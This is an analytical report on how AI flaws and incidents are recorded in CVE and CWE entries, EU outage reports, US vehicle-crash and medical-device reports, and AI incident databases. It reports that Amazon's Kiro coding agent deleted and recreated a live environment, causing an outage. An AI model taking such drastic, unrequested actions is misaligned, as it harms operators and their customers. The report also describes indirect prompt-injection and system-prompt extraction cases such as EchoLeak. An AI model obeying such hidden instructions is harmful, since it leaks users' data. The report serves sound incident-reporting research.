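The CVE list is a poor guide to where AI flaws lie, because CNAs, the organizations that assign CVE numbers, can keep model flaws out of it. OpenAI is the CNA for its own products, and its policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, and reserves them mainly for software it distributes.

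The 2023 attack that made ChatGPT output its training data worked on a model running on OpenAI's servers. A similar discovery today would probably get no CVE number unless a Root stepped in. A practical justification for the policy is that customers can't patch OpenAI's servers, so a record would give them nothing to install. But customers who had trained a model on their own files might still want to know that it could reproduce text from those files.

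Microsoft assigns CVE numbers to flaws in Copilot even though Copilot, like ChatGPT, runs on its maker's servers, and the CVE format has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. If Copilot had more records than ChatGPT, the difference would therefore reveal more about the two companies' policies than about their models. OpenAI's approach also seems to conflict with the rule against deciding by type of technology alone, which mentions cloud services as well as AI, though the word "generally" leaves OpenAI room to comply.

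Many AI companies have no policy that mentions such flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to mention AI vulnerabilities, while many makers of AI applications had generic policies that did not address AI security. If the working group is right that most flaws arise in applications, reporting instructions tend to be least specific at the companies with the most flaws to report.

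### One number or many

Before chatbots were common, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) presented a thought experiment about what would change if flaws in machine learning had CVE numbers. It considered one kind of number for a flaw in a learning algorithm and another for a flaw in a "model object", meaning a particular trained model. Jonathan Spring later co-wrote the CISA post that called AI a type of software.

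Spring and colleagues argue for giving AI flaws CVE numbers partly because numbers draw attention to them. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which includes only flaws with CVE numbers. Commercial scanners similarly match the software on a computer to a list of CVE records. So a flaw without a number can be well known among researchers and still prompt no action from a security team. Spring and colleagues hoped that numbers would help researchers and security teams communicate.

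Ordinary bugs in machine learning software could already get CVE numbers without difficulty. A memory error in TensorFlow, a library for building models, received one in 2018. CVE numbers for flaws in an underlying method were rarer, but MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, was an earlier example. It has its own number, CVE-2004-2761, because attackers can create two files with the same fingerprint. Every program that relies on MD5 for security has this weakness.

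Under the current rules, if a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions, the CNA must consider whether anyone could use those functions securely. If nobody could, all the affected products share one CVE number. If a secure way exists, each vulnerable product gets its own. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate numbers.

How many CVE numbers prompt injection should get depends on what "securely" means. David C's argument that no complete fix exists for language models suggests a single number for every product that lets a model read a stranger's text, and users of that number would learn little from it. But the travel agency's vendor could have used the same model much more safely by preventing the assistant from emailing strangers. By that reasoning, the vendor's product and every other assistant with the same fault each get their own number. In practice, Microsoft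 has used separate numbers even for leaks within Copilot.

Separate CVE numbers make sense for repair, because each vendor has to change its own access rights, but they also hide a shared cause. Suppose an update made one version of a model twice as likely to follow hidden instructions, and ten vendors used that version. Under the CVE rules, the ten products would share a number if they shared "vulnerable code", but the rules don't settle whether a model's weights are code. If each vendor treated the problem as its own, there would be ten numbers, each with a description of a different assistant.

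A supplier that is a CNA must notify the maker of any component in which it finds a vulnerability. If the maker is also a CNA, the supplier must let it decide first whether to assign a CVE number. The travel agency's vendor might have to follow these rules with the model's developer if it thought the fault was in the model. But a developer with a policy like OpenAI's would probably decline to assign a number, and the vendor's record would be the only one.

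### Labels for AI weaknesses

CWE version 4.20, of April 2026, contained 944 types of weakness. Four of them are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039 covers systems that recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs and don't properly handle inputs altered to fool them.
- CWE-1426 covers products that don't adequately check what a generative AI component produces.
- CWE-1427 covers prompt injection.
- CWE-1434 covers products that run a model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

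MITRE groups the four AI-specific weakness types in a category, CWE-1446, but bars CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from using the category as a label. CWE categories exist to help people browse the list, and MITRE doesn't regard them as weaknesses. The rule prevents lazy labelling, but it also means that a CNA can't label a flaw as specific to AI without choosing one of the four types. If none fits, the CNA has to use a more general label that doesn't mention AI.

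CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* adds 13 ordinary weaknesses that are common in products with AI, such as command injection, missing permission checks, and "execution with unnecessary privileges", which it also calls "excessive agency". This last label describes the vendor's mistake in letting the assistant search the whole customer database. A CNA could reasonably label the travel agency's flaw as prompt injection, unnecessary privileges, or both. If it chose only unnecessary privileges, the record would be correct, but no search for AI labels would find it.

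MITRE acknowledges that the scheme is unfinished, writing in its note on the category that it is "still difficult to distinguish" common AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses. Prompt injection, for example, is named for what an attacker does. The weakness could be that the model can't separate data from instructions, that the vendor trusted the wrong text, or that the assistant had too much access.

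The note also explains that CWE mostly classifies insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. This suits a list that helps people find and prevent flaws, but it is less helpful for locating a model-level cause because it deliberately puts flaws with different origins under one label.

Even the most exact CWE label can leave the cause of a flaw unclear. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a weakness in how a product constructs its prompts. But the entry lists several stages at which the weakness can arise, including product design, configuration and model training. Two products could have the same label when one needs new code and the other needs a retrained model.

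MITRE released CWE 5.0 in October 2026. It added 16 weaknesses, but most of the changes described in CWE's *News & Events* (2026) are to the list's structure. Categories are now called "groupings". Entries can state which aspects of a weakness they focus on, such as the behaviour or the type of technology, and two weaknesses can have an "overlaps" relationship. Entries can also use AI-specific development stages, and the prompt injection entry now lists "AI: Training" among the points where the weakness can be introduced.

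These stages could become useful for finding causes, but at present they describe a type of weakness in general. The CVE record for a particular flaw contains the CWE number, and the CWE entry lists every stage at which that type of flaw might arise. Readers would learn which stage applied only if the CNA stated it in the record.

### EchoLeak beside two other records

The table compares the record for EchoLeak, the Copilot email flaw numbered CVE-2025-32711, with two records from November 2026 that do have the prompt injection label. One is for REMS, monitoring software with a chat assistant, where a flaw lets a logged-in user make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions. The other is for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program with a flaw in the code that finds and loads documents.

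| Field | EchoLeak | REMS | DeepSeek-Reasonix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | A dash | Up to 1.0.0 | 53 versions, from 2.0 to 2.52.0 |
| Words for the flaw | AI command injection | Prompt injection | Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting |
| CWE label | CWE-74; an earlier copy has CWE-77 | CWE-1427 | CWE-1427 and CWE-349 |
| Severity out of 10 | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database | 4.3 or 5.3, depending on the CVSS version | 5.3 to 7.5, depending on the CVSS version |
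| Exploitation | None | Public demonstration | Public demonstration |
| Model and its version | Not given | Not given | Not given, though the product's name suggests DeepSeek |

A search for the phrase "prompt injection" in the descriptions would find only REMS. A search for the label CWE-1427 would find REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix but miss EchoLeak, which has the highest severity of the three. A search for "AI" as a word would find only EchoLeak. Using all three terms would find all three records, but a statistic based on any one term would miss at least one of them.

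Microsoft could have given EchoLeak the exact label, CWE-1427, which was already on the list when the flaw became public in 2025. The record has had broader labels instead. CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, command injection, which is a subtype of CWE-74. Widening the search to CWE-74 would find EchoLeak, but also many flaws in software that contains no AI.

Microsoft may have chosen its label carefully. Under CWE's guidance, a different label might be needed when a product builds its prompts from outside sources that it shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Indirect prompt injection is an attack through material that the model reads, such as an email, rather than through the user's own message. EchoLeak and the travel agency's invoice were both attacks of this kind. When a stranger attacks an innocent user this way, a careful coder who followed the guidance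 might therefore avoid the only label that names prompt injection.

For the DeepSeek-Reasonix record, the CNA, the vulnerability database VulDB, used CWE-1427 together with CWE-349, which covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data. If every CNA did the same for indirect attacks, people could count them separately from cases like REMS, where the user typed the attack. The CVE Program already allows several labels per record, so this would need only a change to CWE's guidance.

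None of the labels would solve the problem in the table's last row. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record lists 53 versions of the program because users need to know whether to upgrade, but it doesn't list any models. If the attack worked with one model and failed with another, neither users nor the model's developer could learn that from the record.

### From 29 records to 6,000

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), a paper from an academic workshop on AI and security, is the largest attempt to count AI flaws across the CVE list. Maugeri used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: no connection with AI, an ordinary flaw in the AI supply chain, or an attack on AI itself, which Maugeri calls "Adversarial AI". The supply chain here includes the software that people use to build and run models. One agent proposed a classification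 and another criticised it, a design known as actor-critic.

About 1.57% of the CVE records (roughly 2,010) were relevant to AI. Ordinary supply chain flaws accounted for 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), about twice the 0.52% (about 670) that concerned attacks on AI. This supports CISA's view that AI security is largely software security. Records with implications for attacks on AI became more common from 2024.

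The agents also sorted the attacks using a standard list from NIST, and some types on that list were underrepresented in the CVE records. Maugeri takes this as a reason for more research and more detailed reporting. These types may also be underrepresented because some attacks don't fit the CVE rules. If someone copies a model by sending it 200,000 questions, for example, the model's owner may see this as a business problem rather than a vulnerability in a product.

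Because this category is so rare, small classifier errors can change the count substantially. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in every thousand unrelated records as an attack on AI, it would produce almost 130 false alarms among the 128,000 records, about a fifth of the 670. At one in 200, nearly all 670 would be false alarms. If the classifier instead raised no false alarms but found only half of the real attacks, the true number would be about 1,340. With one false alarm per thousand unrelated records and a quarter of the real attacks missed, the two errors would partly cancel, and the true number would be about 720.

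These error rates are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones. They could find the false alarms by reading all 670 records, which would take about 56 hours at five minutes each. Missed attacks are harder to find because they would be among more than 127,000 other records, and some could not be identified from the text alone. A classifier would have to know what Copilot is, for example, to recognise the Copilot leak CVE-2025-59252. Maugeri recommends that future studies add the full text of companies' security advisories, which often have more detail than the records.

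The boundary between the two AI categories is another source of error. If hidden text makes a coding assistant run an attacker's program, the case involves both an attack on a model and an ordinary failure to restrict what the assistant can run. A different classifier might put many such cases in the other category, which would change the two-to-one ratio but not the total.

In November 2026 an index run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed only 29 records with the prompt injection label. That figure can't be taken as the number of prompt injections among Maugeri's 670 attacks. The study ended in 2025, whereas the two most recent records in the index are from November 2026. Maugeri's category also includes other attacks, such as poisoned training data and images altered to fool a classifier. The study's agents judged each record by its contents, while the index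 depends on the label that a CNA chose, so EchoLeak could be among the 670 attacks but not among the 29 records.

Given the low number, CNAs seem to use the label rarely. Expel calls prompt injection the most severe way to exploit Claude's tools, yet it lists command execution, data exfiltration and command injection as the three riskiest Claude flaws. The first two terms describe what an attacker achieves, and a record written in those terms could leave out how the attacker manipulated the model.

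Other counts are much higher because they include more kinds of product. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, counts 3,127 flaws in graphics chips and other AI hardware, including their drivers. It gives this as 51.4% of its total, which implies a total of about 6,080. A single flaw can count in more than one of the report's categories.

| Source | What it counts | Records |
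|---|---|---|
| CIRCL's index | Records with the prompt injection label | 29 |
| Maugeri | Attacks on AI, 2021 to 2025 | About 670 |
| Expel | Flaws in products from 50 AI vendors | More than 1,250 |
| Maugeri | Attacks on AI and ordinary flaws in its supply chain, 2021 to 2025 | About 2,010 |
| Trend Micro | AI flaws, including those in hardware and drivers | About 6,080 |

One defensible count of "AI vulnerabilities" can be 200 times as high as another. Most of the flaws in the higher counts are ordinary software flaws. A memory error in a graphics driver, for example, can be serious for a company that runs AI, but it has nothing to do with how a model behaves.

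Expel also tried to measure how many AI flaws attackers exploit. It found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the records it tracks, or a little over 50. But it counts published demonstrations and high predicted risk as evidence, as well as real attacks, so the number of AI flaws that criminals have used could be considerably lower.

### What happens after publication

Other organisations can add to a record after the CNA publishes it, a step known as enrichment. The National Vulnerability Database adds its own severity scores, for example, and CISA adds judgments about urgency. For REMS, CISA took less than a day to record that a demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers could not easily automate it, and that its technical impact was partial. These facts help a security team decide what to fix first, but they don't include the model.

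Analysts who enrich a CVE record can still correct or challenge what the CNA wrote, as they did by giving EchoLeak a second score. An AI specialist reviewing the record could likewise replace a vague label with an exact one.

There may be less and less time for that. The National Vulnerability Database is already struggling, according to Beardsley, and AI tools that find flaws are adding to the work. More than 700 people registered for an online forum in July 2026, where some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before and described backlogs in publishing and enriching CVE records (CVE Program, 2026). Most of the discussion was about AI finding flaws in other software, and little was about flaws in AI.

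If outside reviewers fall behind, the CNA's label is more likely to be the only one. That matters more for AI products than for older software because CNAs have had less practice with the new AI labels. Customers are affected too. Expel checked whether three widely used scanners could detect the riskiest flaws in ten AI products. For Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the scanners covered 22% of the cases, a figure based on only three flaws.

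Language models could do some of the labelling. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE label. They often chose the wrong label within the right family of weaknesses. For prompt injection, this could mean choosing CWE-77 instead of CWE-1427, the same loss of detail as in EchoLeak's record. Okeke warned that the models were graded against labels from the National Vulnerability Database that might contain errors, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

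The CVE Program is also trying to improve labels at the source. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' products. The pilot would initially last six months. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and complete CWE labels, and have people validate each finding.

These companies know more than anyone about how models fail, so they could write unusually good records of AI flaws. But the pilot has no specific requirements for flaws in models, and a participant may not assign a number to a flaw in a product whose maker is already a CNA. If Anthropic found a flaw in an OpenAI model, OpenAI would decide whether to assign a number. Participants must also identify each product by its repository or download, and a model that runs only on its developer's servers has neither.

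## What outage, vehicle and medical device reports show

Outage reports usually have to give a cause, whereas a CVE record can leave out why a flaw exists because its readers mainly need to know whether to update. Europe's two main lists of outage causes are detailed, but neither mentions AI. In the United States, by contrast, companies file automated vehicle crash reports only if an automated system was driving or helping to drive. Comparing the outage and crash reports gives some idea of what a question about AI would add.

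### Two European lists of causes

Under DORA, financial firms don't have to give the cause of an incident until the last of their three reports. The form in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) lists five broad causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external events. A firm chooses one or more of these, then selects from more than two dozen narrower causes, such as ageing hardware, miscommunication or a third party's failure. Some of the narrower causes are divided further, into options such as change management and insufficient software testing.

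None of these options mentions AI. But the firm must also describe the sequence of events and all the underlying reasons in its own words, and it should give version information for affected software if it has any. A bank whose AI agent deleted a payment file could therefore name the agent, the model and the version. But such cases would be hard to count, as with the draft EU breach form.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers the first year of these reports, when firms recorded 3,383 major incidents. Firms attributed half of them to system failure, 32% to external events, 19% to process failure and 12% to human error. The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can choose several causes. The report's summary mentions AI only as a tool that attackers might use.

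Firms were still learning to use the form. The authorities left out about 15% of the year's incidents because no final report had arrived by the cut-off date, and some firms had entered dates in a field meant for sums of money. A new question about AI would probably get some poor answers in its first year too.

About 29% of the incidents began with a third party's failure, and the affected firm may know little beyond which third party failed. In February 2025, a malfunction in a storage component took T2, a central European payment system, offline for about ten hours. A bank that couldn't make payments could accurately report the cause as "third-party failures", but only T2's operator could identify the storage component. The authorities could still see that many reports had the same cause, because the reports arrived together and the outage was widely known. They would have more trouble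 spotting a shared cause if a fault in an AI model disrupted different firms in different months.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses a simpler list for telecoms. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 significant incidents in 2024. It classifies 113 as system failures (60%), 35 as human errors (19%), 25 as natural phenomena (13%) and 15 as malicious actions (8%). These add up to 188, so each incident was assigned exactly one root cause. A separate flag marks 65 incidents as third-party failures.

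An incident can also have several "technical causes". If a storm brings down power lines and a phone network fails, the root cause is natural phenomena, and the technical causes might be heavy wind, a cable cut, a power cut and flat batteries.

If an operator's AI agent installed a bad update, the technical cause would presumably be "faulty software change/update". ENISA's data already divide incidents with that technical cause between two root causes. Of the 29 in 2024, 13 were classed as human errors and most or all of the others as system failures. Users lost 341 million hours of service to the human errors and 183 million to the system failures. Either category can be reasonable for an ordinary update, since a person approved it and the software then failed. Choosing between them would be harder if an AI agent were doing a job that an engineer used to do, and neither category would separate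 the agent's mistakes from ordinary ones.

Broad categories can hide the reasons for a change even when AI isn't involved. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, reports that system failures dominated EU-wide figures for years until malicious actions suddenly overtook them in 2025. It complains that ENISA's graphs "simply give no answer" as to why. An increase in AI failures might not show up in the graphs, because these failures would be a small part of a very large category.

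### Amazon and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions, in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

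Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

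The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper and Amazon seem to disagree mainly about where in the company the second event happened.

Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times's original story included Amazon's explanation. An employee had too much access, and an agent used that access to take a drastic step. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro deleted the environment, when an engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair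 first.

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so the tool's choice matters to them too. Those sales also give Amazon a commercial reason to blame the permissions instead of the tool. Outsiders can't easily check the newspaper's account either, because its sources are anonymous.

Neither of the European reporting schemes covered this outage, but the table shows how their categories might apply to a similar one.

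| What the reporter considers the cause | ENISA's telecom list (one root cause) | DORA form (any that apply) |
|---|---|---|
| An employee had too much access | Human error | Human error: mistake; process failure: identity and access management |
| The agent chose to delete a working environment | System failure | System failure: other |
| Nobody reviewed the change | Human error | Process failure: change management |
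| A supplier's service stopped working | System failure or human error, plus the third-party flag | External event: third-party failures |

If a form allowed only one root cause, Amazon would presumably choose human error, while an official who believed the Financial Times's sources might choose system failure. Either way, the statistics would record one side of the dispute as fact. The DORA form would allow both answers, though a company could still choose only the one it preferred. None of the categories would show that an AI agent had made the change, so a reader would have to find that in the text.

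The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system, whereas Amazon's statement attributes it to user error. The recorded cause therefore depends on which source a researcher uses. The entry also counts the disruption as harm to critical infrastructure, which seems exaggerated for a cost-tracking tool in one region.

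A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about an internal document prepared for a meeting on the outages. The document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions.

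Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which has some merit because the old page could also have misled an engineer who read it directly. But a report that listed only "human error" would omit that the advice came from an AI tool. The deletion may have been an honest correction to a draft, but when a company makes such a correction before reporting to an authority, the authority cannot judge whether the correction was right.

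### Crash reports that name the system

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports for automated vehicles since June 2021, under its Standing General Order. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The order covers certain crashes in which the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

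The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control the speed while a person supervises. The form has fields for the make and model of the vehicle, the automated system and its version, the speed, the road and weather conditions, what the vehicle hit, any injuries, and a description of the crash.

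Manufacturers and operators have to file the reports. Unlike the travel agency's staff, they usually know which version of the software was running.

The reports have helped NHTSA find recurring faults. In May 2024 it opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 incidents, some of which it had learned about through the order. They included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis because software from before November 2024 made them more likely to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A regulator of AI models would similarly want to know which mistakes recur and which versions make them. But Waymo had designed the software, operated the cars and filed the reports, and reports from ten vendors using the same language model would be much harder to compare.

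NHTSA's crash form has no field for why Waymo's software failed to avoid a chain, so the agency had to investigate and ask the company. A company can also correctly report that a car was driving itself and still omit the most important facts. In October 2023 a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. In its first reports to NHTSA, Cruise disclosed that the robotaxi had been driving itself but did not mention the dragging. Cruise later explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

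Companies also can't report crashes they don't know about. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it found that Tesla largely received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. A company whose cars send back more data could therefore file more reports than Tesla even if its cars crashed less often. The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.

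Companies have been able to ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the description of the crash from the public as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. NHTSA also warns that some charts add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash and give different details.

A car that makes a dangerous mistake without crashing doesn't trigger a report. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA had learned of the problem from a video and a school district's complaints, since the cars hadn't hit anyone.

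NHTSA revised the order in 2025. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that report too few crashes. It still values the programme, and its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the agency's request, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, for approval to collect the reports for another three years.

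NHTSA's own studies draw on four years of crash reports. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) classifies 1,493 crashes that occurred while an automated driving system was engaged, by crash type and by what the vehicle had been doing beforehand, such as turning or standing still. Espeland (2026) presents figures from the same crashes and adds that "no safety claims are being made". This kind of analysis can show which types of crash are common, and so worth investigating, but not what the software got wrong.

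### Medical devices with AI inside

Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which the FDA set up long before it authorised most AI devices. Researchers can still find reports on AI devices, even when the reports don't mention AI, because the FDA also publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised.

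Lyell, Wang and colleagues examined 266 reports of safety events from 2015 to October 2021 in *More than algorithms* (2023). They attributed 93% to problems with the device and 7% to the way people used it, though the latter were about four times as likely to cause harm. The main contributor, in 82% of events, was the data going into the device. For example, if a scanner takes a blurred image, the algorithm may give a wrong answer or none.

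This supports CISA's view that much of AI safety depends on ordinary engineering around the model. But the share of failures attributed to bad input may be too high, because bad input is easier to notice than a bad judgment. A technician can see that an image is blurred, but if an algorithm misses a tumour on a clear image, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody will file a report.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, tested whether reports contain enough information to tell if AI contributed to a problem. They reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices:

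| Finding | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI potentially contributed | 108 | 25% |
| Not enough information to tell | 148 | 35% |
| Apparently unrelated to AI | 173 | 40% |

These figures suggest how much a single "AI involved" box could inflate a count of AI failures. Reporters would have been correct to tick it on all 429 reports, including the 173 about problems apparently unrelated to AI. The 108 reports are only possible cases, so the reviewers could establish a fault in the algorithm in at most about a quarter of the 429, and probably fewer.

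*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A few products accounted for nearly all of the reports, so we can't infer much from the total about the other devices, which may be safe or may have problems that nobody reports. Babic and colleagues argue that MAUDE is poorly suited to recording some faults typical of AI. For instance, a model might become less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Each wrong result could look like an isolated mistake, so no single event would prompt a doctor to report the decline.

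An increase in reports after AI is added to a device can raise suspicion without showing that the AI was the cause. In February 2026 Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery to which the manufacturer had added AI in 2021. Before the AI was added, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The company that now owns TruDi said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injuries. The increase deserves an investigation, but surgeons may have used the system more often or reported problems more readily. The reports don't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

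### Involvement and cause

The vehicle and medical reports suggest that a question about AI is worth adding to outage forms, mainly because it would help investigators find the relevant cases. NHTSA could look for a pattern in Waymo's crashes because it knew which system had been driving. A European authority studying outages caused by AI agents can't tell from the forms which outages to examine.

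The proposed question about what the AI system did would also help. For Kiro, the answer could be "deleted a live environment while carrying out a repair". Amazon and the Financial Times's sources could perhaps agree on that even while disagreeing about who was to blame. For a medical device, the form could ask what the algorithm received, what it reported, and what the correct result was. Those details would probably have let reviewers classify some of the 148 unclear reports.

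Answering either question would not explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment. To look into that, an investigator could give Kiro the same task and permissions many times in a copy of the environment and count how often it chose to delete the copy. Repeating the test with an earlier version of Kiro would show whether an update had made the behaviour more common. Both tests would require a record of the version and instructions used in the original incident.

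## Whether AI incident databases record the cause better

Anyone looking for recurring faults in AI models can also search public databases dedicated to AI incidents. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, had more than 1,500 entries, and the OECD's monitor, which listed the Kiro outage, had more than 16,600. These figures come from an updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024).

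The OECD's larger total doesn't mean that its monitor has found eleven times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, because the two count differently. Editors at the AI Incident Database create one entry for each alleged harm or near harm and attach news reports to it. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from clusters of news articles about the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so an incident that newspapers cover again weeks later can become several entries.

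The AI Incident Database covers a wider range of events than most of the laws, because it accepts near misses. It also accepts "issues", meaning harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The travel agency's email could therefore get an entry even if a filter had stopped the reply, provided someone reported it.

### Goals, methods and failures

Sidhu and colleagues sort existing schemes by whether they classify incidents by why they happened or by what harm they did. The most detailed scheme for causes is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor designed for the AI Incident Database (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). It has three linked lists: what the system was for, what technology it used, and what technical failure led to the harm.

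News reports usually reveal the first of these and seldom the last, so annotators work from one to the next. One of Pittaras and McGregor's examples is a translation error. In 2017 Facebook's software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. An annotator would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Read the reports and record the goal, which is translation.
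2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and the technologies that annotators recorded for them.
3. Combine these with the reports and expert knowledge of translation software to infer the likely technology, such as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.
4. Search again for incidents that share this technology.
5. Infer the likely technical failures. "Limited dataset" might fit if the model had learned from too little text in the man's dialect.

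The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential failure as one that "probably" did. The annotator also links the label to a passage in the reports and can add a comment explaining the choice. Others can then check the reasoning and change the mark if new facts come out.

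None of the official forms described so far has marks like these. The marks would suit the travel agency's vendor, which might suspect that the model was at fault but be unable to prove it.

Annotators partly infer the cause of a new incident from the causes recorded for similar ones, which can create false patterns. If an early annotator wrongly blamed limited data for a translation error, later annotators might do the same, and the fault would seem to recur. Counting only the known labels would reduce this risk but leave out much of the data.

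### How much is known

In their first trial, Pittaras and McGregor labelled 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They marked 48.7% of all labels as known but give no separate figure for technical failures. Their averages imply about 304 labels, including about 49 for goals, which they say are nearly always known. If all 49 goals were known, only about 39% of the technology and failure labels were.

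*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that GMF covered 188 of more than 750 incidents by 2024, about a quarter. If nobody had labelled more incidents since, the share would have fallen to about an eighth by July 2026.

The database publishes the five most common technical failures under each mark:

| Marked as known | Incidents | Marked as potential | Incidents |
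|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

The table has about twice as many known labels as potential ones. It omits the less common technical failures, so this ratio doesn't cover all of them.

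The known labels also tend to be less specific about the model. "Generalization failure" means a system did badly on inputs unlike those it had learned from, which an outsider can often see from what happened. "Unsafe exposure or access" could describe a product with no fault in its model. Of the five known labels, only distributional bias (training data that represents some groups or cases badly) clearly describes a training problem. Most of the potential labels do, including underfitting, which means the model learned too little from its data. The annotators seem to guess most often about the causes that would be hardest to find in a breach notice or a CVE record.

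Some incidents involve no technical failure. Paeth and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, where the software may do exactly what its user wants. The GMF taxonomy doesn't suit these cases, so a scheme that covered every entry would need other categories.

### Harm, intent and timing

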